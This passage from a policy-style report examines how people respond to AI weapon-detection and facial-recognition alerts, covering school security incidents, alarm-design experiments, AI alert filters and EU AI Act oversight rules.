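At Kenwood, the district's reviewers made the right decision, but it did not reach everyone. Human reviewers let a false alert through at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that ZeroEyes' software flagged a student's clarinet as a gun, the company's analysts failed to reject the alert, and the school went into a "code red" lockdown while police responded.

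The image may have been hard for the analysts to judge. The principal asked parents to talk to their children about "the dangers of pretending to have a weapon", which suggests that the student was holding the clarinet like a rifle. A reviewer who sees a long dark object at a child's shoulder and can't rule out a gun has good reason to send the alert, so the mistake does not prove that anyone trusted the software too much.

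The way the service works may also make it harder for analysts to reject an alert. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* reports that the whole process, from capturing an image to sending officers, is said to take less than five seconds. ZeroEyes told Undark that its analysts see no live footage and that their screens stay blank until the software identifies a gun. This protects students' privacy and spares the analysts hours of dull watching. But an analyst may see a flagged clarinet without having seen the student unpack it a minute earlier.

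It also means that analysts can't catch a gun the software misses, however much they distrust the software, because their screens stay blank unless it flags something.

### Did anyone rely on the silence at Antioch High School?

On January 22, 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria. The student killed a 16-year-old schoolmate, wounded another student and then died by suicide. Omnilert's software was running on the school's cameras and did not detect the pistol.

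Omnilert's chief executive said at the time that the gun had not been visible and that this was "not a case of the firearm not being recognized by the system", according to Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*. The company later told Undark that nobody had brandished the weapon in view of the cameras running gun detection. The school had other cameras that weren't running it, and Omnilert has since recommended that schools turn on detection for every eligible camera. A buyer who counts a school's cameras may overestimate how much of the school the software covers.

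A student who was grazed by a bullet is suing Omnilert and the company that installed the system. The complaint alleges that Omnilert failed to disclose limits involving camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility. No court has ruled on that allegation.

Relying on the software's silence, in the sense used here, means doing less because no alert has sounded. None of these accounts describes anyone doing that, such as a guard who stopped watching the cafeteria feed or a teacher who ignored a warning sign. The shooting was also over so quickly that an alert at the first sight of the gun might have left almost no time to act. Antioch is therefore weak evidence of complacency, although it is strong evidence that the software can fail to alert when a gun is present.

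An institution can rely on a machine even if none of its staff do. Antioch had the cameras but no traditional metal detectors, which critics of the school's security think would probably have found the gun. If the district decided against metal detectors because it had the cameras, then every morning it was treating the lack of an alert as a sign that nobody had brought in a gun. The reports don't establish that the district made that choice.

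Walk-through scanners make this kind of reliance routine, because staff normally let a person in when the scanner stays silent. In 2022, according to police, a student in Utica, New York, took a hunting knife in a backpack through a high school's Evolv scanners and later attacked a classmate with it. The Federal Trade Commission highlighted the case in its action against Evolv, and the district replaced the scanners with ordinary metal detectors. A guard who waves students through after a silent scan is following the procedure, so it would be wrong to blame the guard for complacency.

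### How do police officers treat facial recognition matches?

Live facial recognition software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. When two faces are similar enough, the software alerts police officers, who see both pictures and decide whether to stop the person.

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray observed six of the London police's early trials for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). Of the 42 matches they could analyse, officers rejected 16 and considered 26 good enough to act on. They lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that only eight of the people stopped were the person on the watchlist.

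The officers did use their judgement, since they rejected over a third of the matches. But even if all 16 rejected matches were wrong, the officers still acted on 14 of the 30 known or presumed false matches. Nobody checked the identities of the people they let pass, so the study doesn't show how many wanted people they dismissed. Fussey and Murray thought that officers tended to presume in favour of stopping someone, which is the opposite of the cry-wolf effect, even though the system was usually wrong.

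The 2019 figures are now out of date. London's Metropolitan Police reported that in the year to September 2025 it scanned over three million faces, had ten false alerts and made 962 arrests using the technology. If nearly all those arrests followed correct matches, about 99% of alerts or more were right. Part of the reason is that wanted people are much more common on a London street than guns are in a school. The police made about one arrest for every 3,000 faces scanned.

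An officer who stops everyone the software flags would now seldom be wrong, but would get very little practice at spotting a false match, like the participants whose automation was consistently reliable. When almost every match is correct, someone who is wrongly matched may find it hard to convince an officer that the machine has made a mistake.

### Why do people act on alerts that are usually false?

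After hundreds of false alerts, people should conclude that the next one is probably false too, but they may still have reason to act on it. Under the cost rule in the earlier section on laboratory experiments, even a very small chance of a real threat justifies acting if the feared loss is a massacre.

How small depends on the action. Suppose passing on a message causes 1 unit of harm, a needless armed confrontation with students causes 5,000, and ignoring a real gun causes 1,000,000.

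| Response | Harm if there is no gun | Chance of a gun needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask someone to check | 1 | 1 in a million |
| Send armed police to confront the students | 5,000 | 0.5% |

Suppose also that 1% of the alerts reaching a school involve a real gun, which is a high estimate given Baltimore County's record. Asking for a check and sending armed police are then both justified. But if trained reviewers cancel 99% of the harmless alerts and wrongly cancel 10% of the real ones, only about 0.1% of cancelled alerts involve a gun. At that rate, asking for a check is still worthwhile, but sending armed police is not. On these invented numbers, the principal's message was sensible for someone who had not seen the cancellation, but sending police was a mistake for anyone who knew about it.

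The loss from a message stays at 1 unit only if the person who receives it checks before doing anything drastic. If each recipient simply passes it on, the message leads straight to the armed response, and the loss rises to over 5,000 units. This can happen when a principal assumes that police will look at the picture, while police assume that the school has already looked.

Adding a second reviewer helps less than one would expect if each relaxes because of the other. If one reviewer working alone lets 10% of false alerts through, two equally careful and independent reviewers should let through 1%. If each relaxes and lets 30% through instead, the pair lets through 9%, hardly better than one careful reviewer.

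Some people also see many more false alerts than others. Lon Engel, another of the students' lawyers, told WMAR-2 News that Baltimore County has 12 false positives a day. Divided evenly among 165 schools, that would be about one per school every two weeks. The central safety staff would see a dozen a day and quickly learn what a harmless one looks like. A principal who receives only one school's alerts would see too few to get good at judging them or to grow tired of them.

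No experiment has tested this explanation on school staff or police, and fear of blame would produce similar behaviour. Few people would criticise a principal as harshly for reporting a bag of chips as for ignoring a gun. Under either explanation, people can stay motivated to pass alerts on after many false ones, especially when someone else has to check them.

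## What makes people heed true alerts?

Searching every flagged bag is the surest way to stop screeners from dismissing true alerts, but it is practical only if the scanner flags few harmless bags. In experiments, graded alarms, which show how likely a threat is, have helped students avoid needless responses but have not reliably reduced the number of threats they miss. AI filters can remove most false alerts, but nobody sees the true alerts that the filters remove by mistake.

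### Fewer false alerts

An operator can reduce false alerts immediately by raising the threshold, but the system will then usually miss more threats. However, the alerts that disappear are the weakest, which people often ignore anyway. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, cite evidence that a higher threshold can make people respond to more alarms without changing the total number of threats they miss.

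The airport scanners described earlier show how this could happen. Out of 100 bare explosives, the low-threshold scanner flags 86, and screeners who dismiss half of those alerts act on 43. The high-threshold scanner flags only 60, so screeners would need to act on 72% of those alerts to stop as many, not counting any they find without an alert.

A better detector can reduce false alerts without this trade-off. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a system that waits for a detection to recur across frames before it raises an alert, and gives more weight to the frames where the detector is more confident. This was the main reason its false alarms for fire fell from 52% to 4%, with little loss of sensitivity.

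The system checks its weapon alerts the same way, but that improvement was for fire alerts. Comparing frames should remove momentary mistakes, such as a reflection that looks like a gun for a tenth of a second. It will help less with an umbrella that looks like a rifle from every angle, because the software will probably make the same mistake in each frame. Waiting for more frames also delays the alert slightly, and the system could miss a gun that is visible only briefly.

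### Thresholds that adapt

A fixed threshold can't suit every situation. Under the cost rule described earlier, a system should raise more alerts when a threat is more likely. Raising more may also help when the person on duty is struggling to spot threats unaided.

Zhou and Liao (2023), in *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support*, proposed alerting software that would lower its threshold when a person's brain signals suggested that they could not recognise a hazard. They chose to track performance instead of workload because making a job easier can also make people less alert. They cite an earlier experiment in which software helped people find targets only when their performance on another task called for it. Those people had a lower workload and better awareness of the situation than people who always or never had the help.

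Zhou and Liao tested whether brain signals could indicate performance. They recorded construction workers' brain activity with electrical sensors while showing them 120 photographs of building sites, half of which showed hazards. They divided the 70 workers whose data they analysed into high, medium and low performers. A neural network then used the recordings to predict each worker's group and was right about 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

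Zhou and Liao did not build or test the alerting system, so their experiment doesn't show that an adaptive threshold would make anyone heed more alerts. The 70% may also be too high. The researchers used 80% of the recordings for training and 20% for testing, apparently without keeping all of each worker's recordings in the same set. If so, the network may partly have learned to recognise individual workers. Guards would also have to agree to wear a cap of 32 electrodes.

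An operator could also adjust the threshold more simply, without brain signals, by lowering it in a closed building at night, when anyone on camera is suspicious, and raising it during the morning rush. Staff would need to know about each change, because the likelihood that an alert is true could change too. Otherwise, someone used to false alerts during the day could wrongly dismiss a much more reliable one at night.

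### Alarms that show how likely a threat is

An ordinary alarm, which researchers call a binary alarm, gives the same signal whether the software rates a threat as nearly certain or only slightly likely. A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, uses different signals for these cases, such as a red alarm and a yellow warning. The score the software gives each object usually already provides the information needed to choose between them.

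*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared binary and graded alarms while participants also did another task. The binary alarms were true 43% of the time. The graded system used the same threshold but split its alerts into alarms, 88% of which were true, and warnings, 29% of which were true. Participants responded to about 70% of the binary alarms, compared with 99% of the graded system's alarms and 31% of its warnings. They also trusted the graded system more and did better at both tasks when using it.

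These figures don't imply that people heeded more of the true alerts. In a later experiment with the same reliabilities, each system raised 68 alerts, 29 of them true. With that mix, participants who could not tell true alerts from false ones of the same colour would have responded to about 20 true and 27 false alerts from the binary system, and about 19 true and 13 false alerts from the graded one.

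In that later experiment, Wiczorek and colleagues gave 44 students a binary alarm or a graded alarm with one or two levels of warning. In a simulated chemical plant, the students checked containers, 30% of which were faulty, and could not check whether an alert was right. The true and false columns below are estimates based on how often each kind of alert was true.

| Alarm system | Alerts answered (of 68) | True alerts answered (of 29) | False alerts answered (of 39) |
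|---|---|---|---|
| Binary alarm | 38 | 16 | 22 |
| Alarm plus one level of warning | 28 | 18 | 10 |
| Alarm plus two levels of warning | 29 | 20 | 9 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with graded alarms, and the fewest with two levels of warning. Most of the improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The number of faulty containers they missed did not differ reliably between the systems.

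Students with two levels of warning answered only one of the 34 weakest warnings. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that the students may have treated those warnings as if the light were green, turning the system into a binary alarm with a higher threshold. If so, an operator could get the same benefit by raising the threshold of a binary alarm. About six of the 30 faulty containers were among those weakest warnings, so ignoring them meant missing faults.

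Unlike these students, guards can usually check an alert by looking at a picture. In Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment, being able to check alerts improved decisions with both binary and graded alarms, but slowed participants' other work only with binary ones. The best results came from graded alarms that people could check.

#### Graded alarms for subway X-rays

Graded alarms may even make people worse at using a good detector. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, asked graduate students to look for knives, guns, scissors and cutters in X-ray images of bags. The software was right about 70%, 80% or 90% of images, depending on the group. Each student judged 100 images with each of three kinds of help:

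- **Binary alarm:** the software labelled each image "Danger" or "Safe".
- **Graded alarm:** it could also say "Warning" or "Possible safe" when it was less confident.
- **Automated decision:** it hid the images it judged safe, and the student checked only the rest.

Airports use "automated decision" to mean nearly the opposite. A flagged bag goes straight to a search, and screeners still look at the images that triggered no alert.

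With binary alarms, students were better than the software at telling dangerous bags from safe ones. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 70% higher than that of software that was 70% reliable, but only 11% higher than that of software that was 90% reliable. With graded alarms and 90% reliable software, their average d′ was 1.87, below the software's 2.56. They would have matched the software by always following its advice, so they must have overruled it when it was right. Zhou thinks the extra messages confused them.

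Zhou analysed data from only 18 students, six at each level of reliability, so one or two confused students could have changed the result. The difference between binary and graded alarms was statistically reliable only at 90%. Zhou also excluded a student who had been less accurate than the software, which makes human judgement look better than it was. The experiment is weak evidence that graded alarms do harm, but it is a reason to test them before installing them.

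The students' opinions of automated decision suggest a risk of complacency. Students with 70% reliable software disliked having images hidden, while those with 90% reliable software rated automated decision highest on every measure of trust, though most of the differences were not statistically significant. In interviews, the latter group said their confidence grew as they saw the software perform consistently. But it hid about one in ten forbidden items, and the students could not see those misses.

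#### What would the grades mean at a real checkpoint?

Forbidden items were in 30% of Zhou's images, so most of the software's "Danger" messages were true. If the 90% reliable software kept the same hit rate and false-alarm rate for each message but only 1% of bags held a forbidden item, most would be false:

| Message | True in the experiment | True if 1% of bags hold a forbidden item |
|---|---|---|
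| "Danger" (binary alarm) | 79% | 8% |
| "Danger" (graded alarm) | 89% | 16% |
| "Warning" (graded alarm) | 43% | 2% |

A screener would then see five false "Danger" messages for every true one and might learn to discount even the strongest grade. The grades would still help a busy screener decide which bags to examine first, because a "Danger" message would be about nine times as likely to be true as a "Warning".

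An alert that gives the correct probability of a threat could describe the risk more accurately than a verbal warning. In the road-salting experiment described earlier, telling people the probability of freezing improved their decisions more than reducing false alarms did. A weapon detector would have to combine a score like the 90% alleged in the Kenwood lawsuit with the base rate of weapons to give a real probability.

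### Searching every flagged bag

Screeners can't dismiss a true alert if every flagged bag goes to a further search. In the airport experiments described earlier, detection was best when this happened automatically. If fewer than half of a scanner's alerts are true, CASRA recommends that airports either automate the decision or clearly tell screeners to send every flagged bag for a search. Almost any scanner falls below that threshold when only 1–2% of images contain explosives.

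Huegli and colleagues gave similar advice after their experiment with bombs inside laptops. The software alone would have caught more bombs than screeners using it did. They think passengers could leave laptops in their bags if staff searched every bag the software flagged. Passengers would unpack faster and use fewer trays, which could make up for some of the time spent on searches.

The workload depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Suppose 1,000 bags pass through a checkpoint, 10 of them with explosives, and a search takes two minutes:

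| Scanner | Explosives flagged | Harmless bags flagged | Total searches | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate 86%, false-alarm rate 20% | 9 | 198 | 207 | 6.9 hours |
| Hit rate 60%, false-alarm rate 5% | 6 | 50 | 56 | 1.9 hours |
| Hit rate 80%, false-alarm rate 5% | 8 | 50 | 58 | 1.9 hours |

If the checkpoint screened 200 bags an hour, the 1,000 bags would take five hours. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the searches would need more than one full-time member of staff. At 5%, one person could do them in less than half the shift. This is consistent with computer simulations cited by CASRA, which suggest that airports could check 5% of bags for traces of explosive without extra staff.

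The scanner in the last row performs as manufacturers expect newer machines to. It flags nearly as many explosives as the first scanner but leads to only slightly more than a quarter as many searches. Better scanners could therefore reduce the cry-wolf effect mainly by making it practical to search every flagged bag, even if most alerts were still false.

An instruction to search every flagged bag doesn't help with threats that the software misses. Huegli and colleagues stress that screeners must still examine every image for bombs. Screeners may struggle to keep doing this if the software makes all the decisions about alerts and they rarely find anything it missed.

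The cry-wolf effect could also move to the person who searches the bags. Airports project fake bombs into X-ray images, but the bags themselves don't contain them, so the searcher finds almost nothing except in undercover tests. After hundreds of harmless bags, the searcher may swab the next one carelessly or look only at the top layer. The screener experiments measured which bags people sent for a search, but not how well anyone searched them. An airport that adopts this remedy should therefore run undercover tests of the search as well as the X-ray screening.

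Making a response compulsory is also reasonable only if that response does little harm when the alert is false. Opening a bag delays a passenger by a few minutes, but sending armed police after every flag from a school camera would endanger students. A school could instead require someone to look at the picture and record a decision, and let trained staff choose what to do next.

### A second reviewer

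A second reviewer can remove false alerts before they reach the person who has to act, as Omnilert's monitoring service does for schools. The reviewer could also be an AI model. Computer security teams already use AI this way, because they receive far more alerts than analysts can read.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) surveys 87 studies of AI tools that screen security alerts. Some tools filter out alerts that are probably harmless, while others rank alerts, group related ones or explain them. A filter learns from analysts' past decisions or from patterns in the alerts. Its designers try to remove as many alerts as possible while losing less than a set share of real attacks, typically 2%.

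One system cut analysts' workload by about 90% and, by its developers' measure, almost never underestimated a risk. Another halved the number of false alerts. But Ndichu and colleagues found that only a small share of the studies tested a tool in a working security centre. The system that halved false alerts had no long-term evaluation, and filters can become less accurate as attacks and normal activity change. Attackers can also disguise an attack so that the filter classifies it as normal.

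A vision-language model, which can answer questions about a picture, could filter camera alerts in a similar way by checking whether a flagged object is a gun or an umbrella. The results from computer security don't show how well that would work. The model would help most if it could recognise the objects that the detector mistakes for guns, and less if both made the same mistakes, as in the earlier example of two scanners.

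#### How a filter changes the risk

Suppose a surveillance system raises 10,000 alerts, 10 of them true. A filter removes 90% of the false alerts and 2% of the true ones. The guard sees about 1,000 false alerts instead of nearly 10,000, and on average 9.8 of the 10 true ones. The share of alerts that are true rises from 0.1% to about 1%.

If the guard still dismisses half of the true alerts, the filter saves a lot of time, but the guard catches no more threats than before. The guard catches more only by using that time to look more carefully or by taking the remaining alerts more seriously. If the filter wrongly removed 20% of true alerts instead of 2%, the guard would have to act on 62.5% of those that remained to catch as many threats as before.

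A threat is also harder to notice when the filter removes its alert, because the guard no longer has a chance to see the alert and may assume that all is well. The filter then reduces some of the risk of the cry-wolf effect but adds a risk of complacency. Ndichu and colleagues warn that when analysts can't see why a tool removes alerts, they may trust it too much or too little.

Checking a random sample of the removed alerts would rarely reveal the problem. In the example with a 2% error rate, the filter removes about 9,000 alerts, and on average only 0.2 of them are true. Someone who reviewed 500 of the removed alerts would have about a 1% chance of finding a true one.

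Staged threats are a better test. If an operator ran 150 independent test images of guns through the filter and it removed none, the operator could be about 95% confident that it would remove fewer than 2% of similar images. The test would be weaker evidence about guns that looked different, such as those in poor light or partly hidden by a coat.

#### AI that explains instead of removing

An AI reviewer could also give the guard more information while leaving every alert in the queue. Ndichu and colleagues describe a study of 45 security analysts who sent 3,090 queries to the language model GPT-4 over 10 months. The analysts used it mainly to make sense of what they were seeing, not to make important decisions. In Microsoft's trial of its own AI assistant, 149 novices worked about 26% faster and were 7% more accurate. Microsoft had an interest in the result, and the trial was not blinded.

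For camera alerts, such an assistant could show the few seconds before the alert or point out that the object has a handle like an umbrella's. This would avoid silently removing true alerts, but the guard would still have just as many alerts to check. A convincing but mistaken explanation could also persuade the guard to dismiss a real gun.

### Training, feedback and authority to cancel

Training can teach staff how often alerts are true and what the software tends to mistake for a weapon. But it can't remove any incentive guards have to wave people through, and it doesn't stop people from missing rare targets. A fixed procedure may help more. Ndichu and colleagues report that, in studies, security analysts made better and more consistent decisions when they had a clear structure for investigations. A guard's procedure might be to check the marked object, then the rest of the image, then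 the moments before the alert.

Feedback is harder to provide because real threats are so rare. Guards who learn the outcome of every alert will mostly hear that nothing was there, which could strengthen the cry-wolf effect. In the rare-target experiments described earlier, people became even more reluctant to report a target when they got feedback after every image. Planted threats make feedback more useful because people learn what they missed as well as what they needlessly reported.

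Guards' decisions can also improve the software. If guards mark hundreds of alerts about scooters as false, engineers can retrain the detector to ignore scooters. But if guards wrongly dismiss true alerts, the software may learn to stop raising them. Ndichu and colleagues warn that this kind of feedback could gradually create blind spots, which an attacker might cause deliberately. Someone should therefore check a dismissal before engineers use it for training.

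#### What did Maryland's inspector general recommend?

Each of the inspector general's three recommendations after the Kenwood incident, as The Baltimore Banner reports them, has a possible benefit and a possible cost:

| Recommendation | How it could help | What it could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Review how many people receive alerts | Fewer people could act on a cancelled alert | Some staff might learn of a real gun later |
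| Use Omnilert's app instead of text messages | Everyone would see the alert in the same format | Staff would have to keep the app open or notice its notifications |
| Train senior staff and police twice a year | More people would know who decides | Staff time |

In the earlier example, 12 people received the alert without helping to review it, and there was about an 11% chance that at least one of them would miss the cancellation and raise the alarm. With three such people, the chance would be about 3%.

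The district could also wait to notify everyone else until the reviewers had validated the alert. At Kenwood, this would have spared the principal the misleading picture, because the reviewers cancelled the alert within two minutes. In a real attack, a two-minute delay could be deadly. The shooter at Antioch High School fired ten shots in 17 seconds.

The Baltimore Banner reports that the district retrained staff and reminded school police officers of the procedure for alerts after school hours. Keeping attendance records, which were missing for the original training, would be an improvement, but they wouldn't show whether a principal would notice a cancellation while zooming in on a picture. The district could test this by sending principals a practice alert, cancelling it two minutes later and recording what they did.

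Reviewers also need the authority to stop a response outside the school. Baltimore County Public Schools' procedure already called for no further safety or police action after a cancellation, but the inspector general found that the district loses control of notifications once police are involved. Training the police should help, but police dispatchers could provide a more direct safeguard by checking an alert's status before sending officers and passing on any cancellation to officers already on their way.

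Stronger authority to cancel also makes a wrong cancellation more dangerous, because a principal who sees a real gun must still be able to call the police. The rule could therefore distinguish between someone who has seen only the alert and someone who has seen the threat.

### What does EU law require?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, but the article does not mention the cry-wolf effect.

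The Act may not cover many of the systems described here. It lists remote facial recognition as high-risk, but software that looks for guns without identifying anyone does not clearly fit any listed category. Airport baggage scanners come under separate aviation security law. Article 14 does not apply to them directly, but EU officials must take its requirements into account when they write detailed rules for AI in airport security equipment.

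For remote facial recognition, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because two reviewers add little protection if each relies on the other to check. EU or national law can waive the requirement for policing and border control where it would be disproportionate, and police are among the main users.

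These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including facial recognition, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

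Even then, the Act will not expressly require anyone to measure how well human reviewers perform. Companies that sell high-risk systems must test them, state how accurate they are and collect data on their performance in use. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. None of these duties specifically includes counting the true alerts that reviewers dismiss or the false ones they approve. A regulator could argue that an organisation can't know its oversight is effective without such a count. The organisation could respond by pointing to its training records and a working override button.
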